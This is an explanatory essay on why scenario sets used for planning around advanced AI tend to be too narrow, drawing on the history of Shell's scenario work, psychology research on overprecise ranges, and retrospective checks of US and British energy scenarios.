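# Why scenario sets for advanced AI are often too narrow, and how to widen them

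## What a scenario set is and how it can be too narrow

A scenario describes, in words or numbers, a future that its authors consider possible but don't claim is the most likely. Scenarios are usually published in a scenario set, a handful meant to be used together. Governments, companies and research groups test their plans against these sets when nobody can predict with much confidence what will happen, as with advanced AI. For example, people drafting an AI law may want to know how it would work if progress stalled, and if AI systems took over most of the research that produces their successors. The test helps only if the set includes something close to what actually happens. Otherwise, the drafters will have tested their law against the wrong conditions, and they will probably find out late.

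### What scenarios are for

The use of scenarios goes back to the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, where the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out hypothetical paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, Kahn believed that planners who refused to think such a war through could not learn which civil preparations would save lives, or which diplomatic moves would inflame or calm a crisis. The word "scenario" came from film. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had moved on to "screenplay", and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

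Business planners adopted the method around 1970. The best known of them is Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, he and Ian Wilson of General Electric changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events to one of several alternative end states, regardless of the steps leading to it. Work on AI uses both senses, and its scenarios are still meant to help with planning. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, offers its scenarios to departments for stress-testing policy, contingency planning and early warning.

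To build a set, analysts first choose drivers, which are factors whose values separate one scenario from another, such as the growth of computing power or the state of US-China relations. They then give the drivers different values and work out the future that follows from each choice. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the criteria the field usually uses to judge the result. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning that it can happen, though it need not be likely. It should also be internally consistent, with no contradictions between its parts, relevant to the decision at hand, and challenging to what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in the set should differ in structure and not merely vary one base case.

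None of the five criteria requires a set to cover what could happen. Four scenarios can be plausible, consistent, relevant, challenging and very different from each other, and still leave out most of the possibilities. Published definitions of "scenario" rarely address coverage either. Spaniol and Rowland counted the words in 77 definitions and found "future" 85 times, "plausible" 19 times and "range" five times. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that there is little research on how to judge any aspect of scenario quality.

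### Too narrow in range, too narrow in kind

A scenario set is too narrow in range when the outcome on some measured quantity falls below its lowest scenario or above its highest. For example, a couple having their kitchen rebuilt plans for eight weeks of work at best and twelve at worst, but it takes nineteen. They had considered delay but underestimated how long it could be.

Another couple planning an outdoor wedding prepares for sun, rain and high wind, but the venue goes bankrupt a week before the day. Adding a hurricane to the weather plans would not have helped. A set is too narrow in kind when the outcome involves a driver, or a combination of drivers, that no scenario in the set contains. For example, a set may include one future with very capable AI in use everywhere and another with weaker AI in limited use, but none in which very capable AI meets legal and public resistance and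 hardly spreads. The Government Office for Science concedes that its own scenarios generally leave out this possibility.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, his account of the Shell work, gives a real example of each. In 1978 a large, well-respected oil company published a range for future world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. This was a failure of range, which a wider band would have fixed, at least on paper.

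The other case comes from Shell itself. The first four scenarios that Wack's team presented to top management in the early 1970s were a surprise-free continuation of existing trends, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, a world economy growing at half the expected rate, and a shift in demand towards coal and nuclear power. Wack thought the set was respectable because it covered a wide span, each scenario was consistent, and it would have met most definitions of what scenarios should be. But none of the four included a breakdown in the flow of oil, which happened within about two years, when Arab producers imposed the embargo of autumn 1973.

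By then, Shell had added the driver that its first set left out, a deliberate limit on production. It found this driver by studying the exporting countries rather than widening its numerical ranges. The planners sorted the countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income usefully, and no country had plenty of both. The countries with the most oil to sell therefore had the least reason to sell it quickly, and a limit on production began to look close to inevitable. The scenarios of September 1972 included a family of futures with a supply disruption in 1975.

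Less obviously, one fault can also occur without the other when a quantity falls well inside the range for a reason that no scenario includes. The planners then make the wrong preparations even though they had the right number.

### Counting hits

Analysts can measure narrowness in range by the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Suppose someone answers ten factual questions, such as the length of the Danube or the population of Peru, by giving a low and a high figure for each, and is 80% sure each time that the truth lies between them. If eight of the ten ranges contain the true value, the hit rate is 80%, which matches the stated confidence. If only five do, the hit rate is 50%, and the ranges were probably too narrow.

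Ten questions are too few to be sure that someone's ranges are too narrow. A person whose ranges do have an 80% chance of containing the truth will still, by bad luck, score six or fewer about one time in eight, and five or fewer about one time in thirty. A fair judgement requires many more ranges, from one person or from many. It also has to take the width of the ranges into account, because anyone can score 100% with ranges as wide as one to a million kilometres for the length of the Danube.

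We can test a scenario set the same way, by counting how many outcomes fall between the lowest and highest values the set gives for them. But most sets don't state a confidence level, so we have no stated figure, such as 80%, to compare with a hit rate of 50%. The quantities also move together. If the economy grows faster than in any scenario, energy use and emissions may well exceed their ranges too, and the three misses are then closer to one independent miss. We can't measure narrowness in kind by counting, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of thing that can happen. Someone has to compare the scenarios with what happened and judge whether the set was too narrow.

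### Whether a scenario set can miss

Many scenario planners would reject this way of scoring scenarios. Later events can't refute a scenario that makes no claim about what will happen, and Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future" (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Kahn insisted that his scenarios were strictly hypothetical, and Wack didn't want probabilities attached to his because they would make the scenarios look like forecasts.

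Wack reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard in the 1972 presentations. The team concluded that it had been pursuing the wrong goal. It had tried to write scenarios that it would not be ashamed of when it later compared them with reality. From then on, it tried to change how managers pictured the world.

A scenario can serve that aim by being implausible. One member of the 1972 set kept oil plentiful through what the team called three miracles: large discoveries in every oil province at once, producer countries content to run down their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. The team did not expect this to happen. They wanted managers to see how much had to go right for business as usual to continue, so it would be absurd to judge the scenario wrong because the miracles didn't occur.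 Kahn's war scenarios are an even clearer example. If one of them helps diplomats avoid the war it describes, it has succeeded, even though anyone checking it against the historical record would find only that it never came true.

*Predicting, deciding, learning* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008), a study of the UK's national climate scenarios, describes three ways to judge scenarios: whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether people went on to make good decisions, and whether the scenarios engaged people and helped them learn. The strongest form of the objection to the first test is that only the other two matter.

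This defence seems right for a single scenario, but it does not carry over to the set. People who test a plan against a set infer that a plan which works across these futures will work in whatever future comes. An earlier edition of the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents scenarios as a way to find a course of action that can "withstand a range of future conditions", and adds that they are not predictions. Both statements can be true, but if the conditions that arrive lie outside the range, the plan has passed an easier test than the one it faces. Expecting a set to include what happens is much less demanding than expecting a correct forecast, and whether the set did so bears directly on whether the decisions were good.

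Readers can also mistake the extremes of a scenario set for the limits of what is possible. The 2026 UK edition labels the two ends of its scale for each driver "Minimum" and "Maximum", and warns that these are not absolute limits. The warning is sound, but a busy official who tests a policy at "Maximum" will naturally assume that it has been tested against the worst case. Readers do not reliably follow the instructions that come with scenarios. Planners tell them to take every scenario equally seriously, but Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, found that teams and executives drift towards the ones that interest them most, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. This is a practitioner's testimony rather than experimental evidence, and it concerns which scenarios people emphasise more than where they think the limits lie. It is still a reason not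 to rely on a brief warning to control how people use a set.

Shell's experience, the field's favourite success story, is also evidence against the objection. Wack claims that the scenarios prepared management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing, and writes that the events of that October convinced the managers who still doubted. The events could convince them because the set included the disruption. Scenario researchers today also check their work against events. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios, started it from the state of the world on 1 January 2021, and compared its output with events in the following years. Its set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. It did not include the production stops of January 2024, which the researchers report as a miss.

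If a scenario set doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, a single outcome outside it is weak evidence that the set was too narrow, because its writers may have had good reason to leave out an unlikely possibility. Repeated misses are stronger evidence, especially when they are in the same direction.

### The kinds of AI scenario set

In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) counted 23 techniques for developing scenarios. Work on AI mostly uses four forms, and each can be too narrow in a different way.

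The simplest scenario set is a single detailed story, such as AI 2027, a dated narrative that splits into two endings. A story can follow causes closely, but it covers only the outcomes in its own branches. A two-axis grid crosses two drivers and describes each of the resulting boxes. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses the speed of progress and the concentration of development as its two main drivers. Any other driver enters a grid only as detail inside the boxes.

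Sets built from many drivers avoid that restriction but can produce too many combinations to think through. The research group Convergence Analysis reviews several such sets. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI developed. Their five drivers had 486 possible combinations, so they examined the drivers one at a time. This leaves out the combinations, where much of the surprise may lie. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 drivers, which yield 15,116,544 combinations, and used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios. The four matched clusters in a survey of experts, so possibilities the experts thought unlikely had little chance of being included.

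The fourth form is a set of computed model runs. Analysts write down how the factors affect one another, and a computer works out the outcomes for many different inputs. The analysts can vary the inputs as widely as they like, but no run will include a factor they didn't put in the model.

Governments use scenario sets to see whether a law or spending plan would survive different rates of progress. Anthropic, an AI developer, has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI safety will be, and uses them to explain what its safety research should achieve in each. Scenarios can also guide forecasting. According to Convergence Analysis, when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners know which question they most need a forecast for.

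## How often people's stated ranges contain the truth

Picking the lowest and highest scenarios in a set is a version of a task that psychologists have studied since the 1960s, in which people give a low and a high figure for a quantity they don't know. These experiments are easier to score than a scenario set because the experimenters know the answers and the participants say how sure they are.

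In a classic experiment reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to estimate ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965, and to give ranges at several levels of confidence. According to Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, only about a third of the 50% ranges contained the true value. The 98% ranges should have missed it 2% of the time, but Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, report that they missed it 42% of the time.

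Alpert and Raiffa then told some students how badly such ranges usually do, and begged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", which meant pushing the ends of their ranges further out. The share of 50% ranges that contained the truth rose from 33% to 43%. But Alpert and Raiffa thought a general instruction to widen wasn't enough, because the results varied so much between questions and between people. A blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), adds that people who know ranges tend to be too narrow may have widened theirs already, and can't easily tell whether to do it again.

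Psychologists use the term overprecision for stating ranges that are too narrow for what one knows. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separate it from two other errors that are also called overconfidence: overrating one's performance and overrating oneself relative to others. Those two often reverse. For example, people tend to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and to think themselves worse than others at hard tasks such as juggling. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, changing the form of the question makes overprecision larger or smaller but doesn't reverse it.

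How often people's ranges contain the truth depends on the subject. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges on twelve quantities each. Half of the students estimated things they had seen or handled, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel or the height of a soft-drink can. Without any warning about overconfidence, their ranges contained the truth 49% of the time, almost exactly the intended 50%. The other half estimated less familiar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, and their ranges contained the truth only 29% of the time. These students realised that they knew less and gave wider ranges, but not wide enough. Their high figure was typically 3.6 times their low one, against 1.7 times for the familiar quantities. The future capabilities of AI are presumably more like the unfamiliar quantities.

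People's ranges can miss the truth too often even when they are wide enough on average. Suppose someone's 80% ranges have the right average width but vary haphazardly, so that some are too wide and others too narrow. The narrow ones lose more hits than the wide ones gain, because the extra width only adds values that were unlikely anyway. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman tested this explanation in 2004 with questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They found that haphazard widths explain some of the shortfall, but the main cause is that ranges are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

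### Experts and professionals

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether experts' ranges contain the truth more often than novices' ranges. They gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Twenty questions were about the university and twenty about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design keeps differences in age or schooling from being mistaken for effects of expertise. Everyone gave 90% ranges, after reading that they should expect about four of the 40 to miss the true answer.

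They missed about 24. Their 90% ranges contained the truth around 40% of the time, compared with typically about half the time in earlier studies. On questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts knew more, and the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If an expert moves the middle of a range ten points closer to the truth but also trims ten points off each end, the range is no more likely to contain the truth.

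On questions that asked for a quantity, the experts' ranges contained the truth somewhat more often than the students' did (43% against 36%). McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the IT industry's enormous numbers, and they expect equal hit rates to be the usual result. Either way, expertise raised the hit rate by a few points at most. But when McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students guessed that experts would hit 75% of the time. People who commission ranges from experts are probably hoping for a similar rate.

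Knowing an industry is different from forecasting for a living, however, and few IT professionals need to estimate how many Americans bank online. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) studied a task closer to people's daily work. Over ten years, they collected more than 13,300 forecasts from financial executives, who gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the US stock market's return. The return fell inside the range 36% of the time.

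The evidence is weaker than that number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns. The decade included the 2008 financial crisis, which finance chiefs could hardly have been expected to foresee, but McGraw Hill's textbook note *Overconfident CFOs* points out that they also substantially underestimated the market's swings in the calmer years. When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges by too little, and those were the periods when their ranges contained the actual return least often. Executives with the most overprecise market forecasts tended to be overprecise about their own firms too.

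*The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David, Graham and colleagues, found that finance chiefs remained overconfident even after the market landed outside their range. They widened their next range, but by too little, because their initial confidence was so strong.

Some professionals have done much better. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which auditors estimated the balances in financial statements. Their 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. The experimenters gave them detailed training and let them revise their answers, so we can't tell how much their auditing experience helped. The study is still evidence that people can give ranges that are about wide enough.

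### Why the ranges are too narrow

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people who give a range anchor on a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Someone who guesses that Americans imported 900,000 cars in 1968, for example, would add and subtract only a few hundred thousand. In one of their experiments, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The typical answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. This shows that even an arbitrary number can shift a guess, but not that anchors make ranges narrow.

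Block and Harper tested the claim that people's ranges are too narrow because they anchor on a silent best guess. Writing the guess down first improved people's ranges. If they were already anchored on it, this should have changed nothing or made the ranges worse. On unfamiliar quantities, the hit rate of 50% ranges rose from about 35% to about 46%. Two later experiments used 90% ranges. In one, students who only kept a best guess in mind did no better than students given no such instruction, and in the other, students who received someone else's guess didn't improve either. Those who wrote down their own guess also rated their ability to estimate the quantity lower than the others did, perhaps because seeing the number on paper made them notice how little they had to base it on. Anchoring on one's own guess, at least in its simple form, therefore can't be the main cause of overprecision.

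Peter Juslin and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that people recall a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all such cases. For example, suppose you want a range for the population of a foreign city, so you recall three comparable cities and use the smallest and largest populations as your ends. If the new city comes from the same group, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It falls inside your range only if it ranks second or third, so your hit rate is 50%. In general, the range covered by *n* recalled cases contains the next one with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so you would need to recall nineteen cases to reach 90%.

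This account predicts that people do better when someone else supplies the range and they only judge how likely it is to contain the truth. A small sample understates the spread on average, but the share of the sample that falls inside a fixed range is right on average. Tversky and Kahneman found a difference of this kind. By Block and Harper's calculation, one group's 80% ranges contained the true value 52% of the time. A second group judged the odds that the true values lay above or below the first group's middle estimates, and was too cautious. This fits the account only in part, because the account predicts that overconfidence should shrink, not reverse. The account can also explain why experts do no better, if people are limited by how many cases they can hold in mind rather than by how many they have met.

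Yaniv and Foster think that people give narrow ranges because wide ones are useless to listeners. A forecast of 2–20% inflation, for example, is likely to be right but too wide to be useful. In an earlier study, they asked people to compare two estimates of the number of United Nations members, 140–150 and 50–300, and told them that the right answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the right answer.

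In a 1997 study by Yaniv and Foster, three groups of about 44 students answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group gave 95% ranges, another gave a best guess plus or minus an error, and the third chose between coarse and fine scales as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The widths of the ranges hardly differed between groups, and the ranges contained the truth 43%, 45% and 55% of the time, respectively. In all three groups, students tended to give wider ranges on questions where their own answers were further from the truth. Yaniv and Foster conclude that listeners should read a range as a sign of roughly how large an error to expect, not as a pair of limits.

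If people give narrow ranges to be informative, overprecision should shrink when a narrow answer brings no credit. If they do so because they are drawing on small samples, it should shrink when they can recall more cases. Soll and Klayman found that the hit rate of 80% ranges rose from 39% to 57% when they asked for the low and high ends in separate questions, but either explanation could account for this. Two questions may prompt two searches of memory, and they also remove the reward for a narrow range, since a low end of 50 million is no less informative than one of 60 million.

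### Whether people mean 90%

These results support a more sceptical reading of the whole literature, in which much overprecision comes from people misunderstanding the question. Few people use 90% ranges in ordinary life, so when an experimenter asks for one, they may give the kind of range they would give a friend, which is not meant to be right nine times out of ten.

In Yaniv and Foster's study, the 95% ranges students gave were about as wide as the ones students gave when imagining small talk. Block and Harper asked some students for 50% ranges and others for 90% ranges on unfamiliar quantities, and both groups' ranges contained the truth about 35% of the time. People also don't seem to believe their own stated confidence. McKenzie and colleagues report a consistent finding that when people are asked how many of their ranges contained the truth, their answers fall between their stated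 confidence and their actual hit rate.

Overprecision persists even when nobody mentions a confidence level. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore penalized errors in one direction more than errors in the other, and measured how far people shifted their estimates to avoid the larger penalty. Someone who needs to catch a train should likewise leave earlier the less sure they are of the journey time, so you can judge their uncertainty from the size of the margin they allow. Participants shifted their estimates too little, given how limited their knowledge was.

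Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, asked people about random processes with known probabilities, such as a ball bouncing down through rows of pegs. People's beliefs about where the ball would land were too spread out, which sounds like the opposite of overprecision, yet their confidence ranges still contained the outcome too rarely.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, explain how people's beliefs can be more spread out than reality and still too narrow for what they know. People can be unsure how much outcomes vary, and also where the distribution lies. Suppose commuting times in Austin, Texas, are sorted into five bands, with 40% of commuters in the most common band and 15% in each of the others. If you know which band is the most common, you should give a 40% chance that a random commuter falls in it. If you are only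 60% sure that you have picked the right band, the chance for your band is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%, or 30%. Uncertainty about the location always calls for a wider spread of beliefs than the real distribution has.

Soll and colleagues then tested whether people make this adjustment, using questions on topics such as commuting, incomes and house prices in US cities that they had picked at random. Random selection guards against a problem critics have suspected in quiz studies, that they find overconfidence partly because researchers choose tricky questions. One group estimated the share of cases in the most common band, without having to identify it. Their average estimate was 42%, and the true share was 41%. A second group picked the band they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random case fell in it. They said 41%, but the bands they picked held only 28% of cases.

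So these people had a good idea of how much the world varies, but made almost no allowance for being wrong about where the middle was. They had some awareness of their ignorance. When the researchers asked how sure they were of having picked the right band, those who felt unsure gave lower chances, but those who felt very sure gave chances that were too high even by the general view of how common the top band is. Soll and colleagues think people average their two uncertainties when they should add them. Participants earned more for accurate answers and weren't asked for a range, so neither a wish to be informative nor the phrase "90% range" can explain the result.

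Overprecision is probably real but smaller than the most quoted figures suggest. When people's 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time, the gap reflects both overconfidence and a misunderstanding of the request. Researchers who study what people believe have to separate these causes, but both mislead a planner who reads the range literally. McKenzie and colleagues mention a leading US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of future sales and used it to decide the capacity of a new factory. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory couldn't meet it. The shortfall would have been the same even if the staff had only meant the range as a rough guess.

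### From single quantities to scenario sets

AI scenario sets probably err in the same direction, by being too narrow. Their authors give ranges for unfamiliar quantities, on which hit rates are low, and wait years to find out whether they were right. Choosing authors who know the field should improve where the set is centred, but there's little reason to expect the set to contain the truth more often. The pressure to give informative answers may be even stronger than in the laboratory. A set that runs from complete stagnation to machines doing all human work within five years might well contain the outcome, but a minister might well find it as useless as an inflation forecast of 2–20%.

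The small-sample arithmetic also applies to scenario sets. If four scenarios were as good as random draws from whatever might happen, the outcome on any one measure would fall between the lowest and highest of them only 60% of the time. Scenario authors choose their extremes on purpose, so they can do better than that.

The hit rates from these experiments, including the 40%, are not a good estimate of how often scenario sets contain the truth, partly because most sets state no confidence level. Most participants also worked alone and were trying to say what was true, whereas a scenario team usually argues, often consults models, and tries to challenge its readers. This can push the team's extremes further out than any member's own 90% range. The team's range can also end up narrower if members talk each other into agreement.

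A scenario set can also fail as a whole when each of its ranges looks reasonable, because all of them have to contain the truth. If a set gives ranges for five independent quantities, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each range really has a 50% chance, the chance for all five is 3%. The quantities in an AI set aren't independent, so the true figures would be higher than these.

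None of these experiments measures narrowness in kind, because the participants always knew which quantity they had to estimate. People who write scenarios must first decide which quantities and events to consider. Shell's planners could have given a well-calibrated range for oil demand in the early 1970s without thinking of an embargo.

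## How energy scenarios compared with what happened

Governments have published energy projections for decades, and they also record how much energy people use each year and what it costs. We can therefore score energy scenarios much as psychologists score quiz answers given as ranges. Actual outcomes fell within the range of the best-studied set of scenarios less often than correct answers fall within most quiz-takers' ranges, although the set's publisher never stated a confidence level.

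### The US Annual Energy Outlook

That set comes from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* gives a central projection, called the reference case, and scenarios around it. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) counted how often the actual values fell within the range of the scenarios. They checked 18 quantities, such as the price of oil, natural gas production, electricity sales and household energy use, in the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because the agency revised its reference case that year but not the scenarios around it. For each future year, the range ran from the lowest value in any scenario to the highest. This is generous to the EIA, since the ends of the range could come from different scenarios in different years.

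On average, the ranges contained the actual value 14% of the time for dates one to eight years after the outlook came out. The ranges from the finance chiefs who forecast the stock market contained it 36% of the time.

Like the finance chiefs' figure, the 14% is less precise than it looks, because all the outcomes come from the twelve years from 2004 to 2015, which included the 2008 financial crisis. The study also counts oil, gas and coal prices twice, once adjusted for inflation and once unadjusted. But 14% is so low that these problems are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

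The ranges also varied greatly in width from one outlook to the next, and tended to be wider when the agency published more scenarios. Their width therefore depended partly on a publishing choice that had little to do with how uncertain the future was. The 2016 outlook had unusually many scenarios, and Kaack and colleagues note that some ranges of this kind may be about as wide as the agency's past errors would justify.

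### A range built from past errors

Kaack and colleagues compared the scenarios with a much simpler way to get a range, which is to look up how wrong the agency has been before. Suppose it is 2016 and you want a range for US electricity sales in 2024. You would go through these steps:

1. Collect the agency's old projections that looked equally far ahead.
2. Divide each projection by what actually happened and subtract one. A projection of 110 against an outcome of 100 gives an error of 0.10, or 10%.
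3. Calculate the standard deviation of these errors, which measures their typical size.
4. Draw a bell curve with that standard deviation, centred on the new reference case. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes will fall within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two.

For electricity sales this far ahead, the standard deviation was 7.6%. If the reference case were 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours, the 68% range would run from about 3,720 (4,000/1.076) to about 4,330 (4,000/0.924).

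The method needs a small change for prices, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. Kaack and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the ratio between projection and outcome. For the oil price, the standard deviation of this logarithm was 0.893, so the ends of the range are found by dividing and multiplying the projection by e^0.893, or about 2.4. A projected price of $80 a barrel would get a range from $33 to $195, and the price should still land outside it about one time in three. A range this wide may reflect the real uncertainty, but it has the same problem as the inflation forecast of 2–20%.

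The researchers fitted the method to the record up to 2002 and tested it on later outlooks. Their score penalises a forecast for putting probability far from the outcome and rewards a narrow curve if it is in the right place. The bell curve beat the scenarios on all 18 quantities. The researchers also tried a more lenient reading, in which the furthest scenario marked one standard deviation, so that outcomes could fall outside it about a third of the time. The bell curve, the best of the four methods tested, still did clearly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. The other three methods used the raw list of past errors, the same list shifted to centre on the reference case, and the variation in the quantity itself.

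In 1994, Alexander Shlyakhter and colleagues had already used the outlook's past errors to argue for a safety factor that would widen its ranges. Kaack and colleagues added a test on outlooks that hadn't been used to fit the curve.

The method assumes that the agency will be about as wrong in future as it was in the past. This assumption fails when the energy system or the agency's models change. American oil production rose quickly in the shale boom, and many outlooks published around then didn't predict it. Errors from calmer years would give too narrow a range for a period like that. A bell curve may also give too little probability to extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting. And the record is short, with 31 past errors for the nearest years and only 19 for the furthest years analysed.

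Although the bell curve handles change badly, it still beat the scenarios, even on oil production. Its more serious limit for AI planning is that it needs a long series of old projections of the same quantity, made in roughly the same way. It also can't add a driver that the projections left out. Kaack and colleagues suggest publishing scenarios alongside the curve, because scenarios let readers see what the projections assume.

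### How far the outlook's purpose excuses it

The EIA could fairly object that its scenarios are sensitivity runs, meant to show how much the reference case changes when analysts alter one or very few assumptions, not to give a range that contains the actual outcome. The reference case keeps current laws in place, although Congress will surely pass some new ones, so it is not the agency's best guess about the future.

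Sensitivity runs tend to give a narrow range because they change one assumption at a time. For example, slow economic growth, high fuel prices and better technology might each cut energy demand by 5%. No single run would then show demand more than 5% below the reference case, but if all three happened together, demand would fall by about 14%.

The agency wasn't overprecise in the strict sense, because it never said how confident it was, but that doesn't make its range any safer to plan with. The agency has also encouraged readers to treat the range as a guide to uncertainty. Its 2017 outlook said that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" through cases with different growth, oil prices, technology and policy. The appeal to existing law is weaker still for the quantities in this test. New laws can explain some of the misses, but oil prices can change and recessions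 can happen without them, and most of the test covered only a few years ahead, which left less time for laws to change.

### British scenarios and the worries of their day

British energy scenarios had a wider range of authors, including campaigners, academics and several parts of government. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed twelve exercises published between 1978 and 2002 to see whether each set of scenarios included the actual outcome and whether it varied the factors that turned out to matter.

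Energy demand ended up outside the range of the Department of Trade and Industry's projections from both 1995 and 2000. In 1995, the department combined three rates of economic growth, from 1.75% to 2.75% a year, with a low and a high oil price. It expected the six resulting scenarios to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns". In 2000, it combined growth rates and oil prices in the same way, with updated inputs.

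When Trutnevyte and colleagues combined seven of the exercises, the resulting range did contain the path that energy demand took. The range was wide because the scenario authors disagreed. In 1978 the government had published a single forecast of high growth in demand and claimed that it covered "a wide range of possible futures". The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research institute, replied with scenarios in which the economy grew while energy use fell, and Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, described even deeper cuts in energy use.

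But the combined set was right about demand partly for the wrong reasons, and it covered too few kinds of change. The early scenarios assumed faster economic growth than Britain got, and none of the twelve exercises included a recession. In the 1980s and 1990s the government privatised the electricity and gas industries and opened them to competition, which changed who decided what to build and why. No scenario from that time included this, and the scenarios barely mentioned the decline of heavy industry.

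*Reflecting on Scenarios* (McDowall, Trutnevyte and colleagues, 2014) concludes that scenarios mirrored the biggest concerns of their day. After the oil crises of the 1970s, they varied growth, fuel prices and energy saving. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, some left out nuclear power, and after 1997 all dealt with climate change. Nearly all the factors they varied were numbers that an analyst could enter into a model. The scenarios left out privatisation, perhaps because it was not such a number, but McDowall and colleagues say they can't tell whether the scenario writers lacked the tools to model it or thought it irrelevant.

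One scenario proved useful even though its premise never came true. In 1982, modellers at the University of Birmingham ran their model without nuclear power, and the resulting scenario relied on natural gas, which most experts then considered too valuable to burn in power stations. No other scenario of the time showed how important gas would become. Britain kept its nuclear plants and switched to gas mainly because of concern about air pollution from coal.

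### Eighty scenarios and one low line

By the 2000s, British analysts were producing many more scenarios, but these covered few additional kinds of future. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 80 scenarios from that decade, including some written by the Tyndall Centre, the climate research centre where the reviewers work.

In 2022, Britain's homes, businesses and vehicles used energy equivalent to 116 million tonnes of oil, down from 147 million in 2002. The only scenario that came close to this was Red, one of Tyndall's own, which concentrated on reducing demand. Most of the others were well above the outcome, and some had demand rising above its 2002 level.

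The comparison is rough. Most of the scenarios described 2050, so the reviewers drew a straight line from each one's starting year to 2050 and read off the value for 2022. If a scenario had most of its savings coming late, the straight line puts its 2022 demand too low. Comparable demand figures were also available for only some of the 80 scenarios. Demand fell for several reasons, including slow economic growth, the covid pandemic and factories moving abroad, as well as more efficient homes and industry. Hardly anyone in 2005 could have foreseen the pandemic, but scenario writers could have included a weak economy, which would have had much of the same effect on demand.

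Most of the scenarios had carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide out of a power station's exhaust and buries it, working at scale by 2022, often on coal plants. No British power station captures its carbon at full scale. Every scenario also included coal in 2022, with or without carbon capture. Britain did still burn some coal that year, but it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, while all of Tyndall's scenarios, including Red, still had coal in use in 2050. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2022, faster than in most of the scenarios.

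The scenarios sometimes overestimated change, as they did for transport. Transport energy use fell by only about 9% in twenty years, and around half of the scenarios with transport figures projected a larger fall. All of these scenarios also projected a higher share of electricity in transport than the 2% reached in 2022.

### What the modellers said

In February 2026 the Tyndall team showed these results to ten energy and climate researchers, some of whom had worked on scenarios in the 2000s, and asked them what had gone wrong. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

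Several participants pointed to the funders. Government departments commissioned many of the early studies and had their own view of what the question was. Others said that analysts treated the status quo as neutral. Analysts didn't have to defend the assumption that people would fly more, but assuming that people would fly less seemed like making a political point. No scenario in the review included a much smaller economy as a way to reduce energy use.

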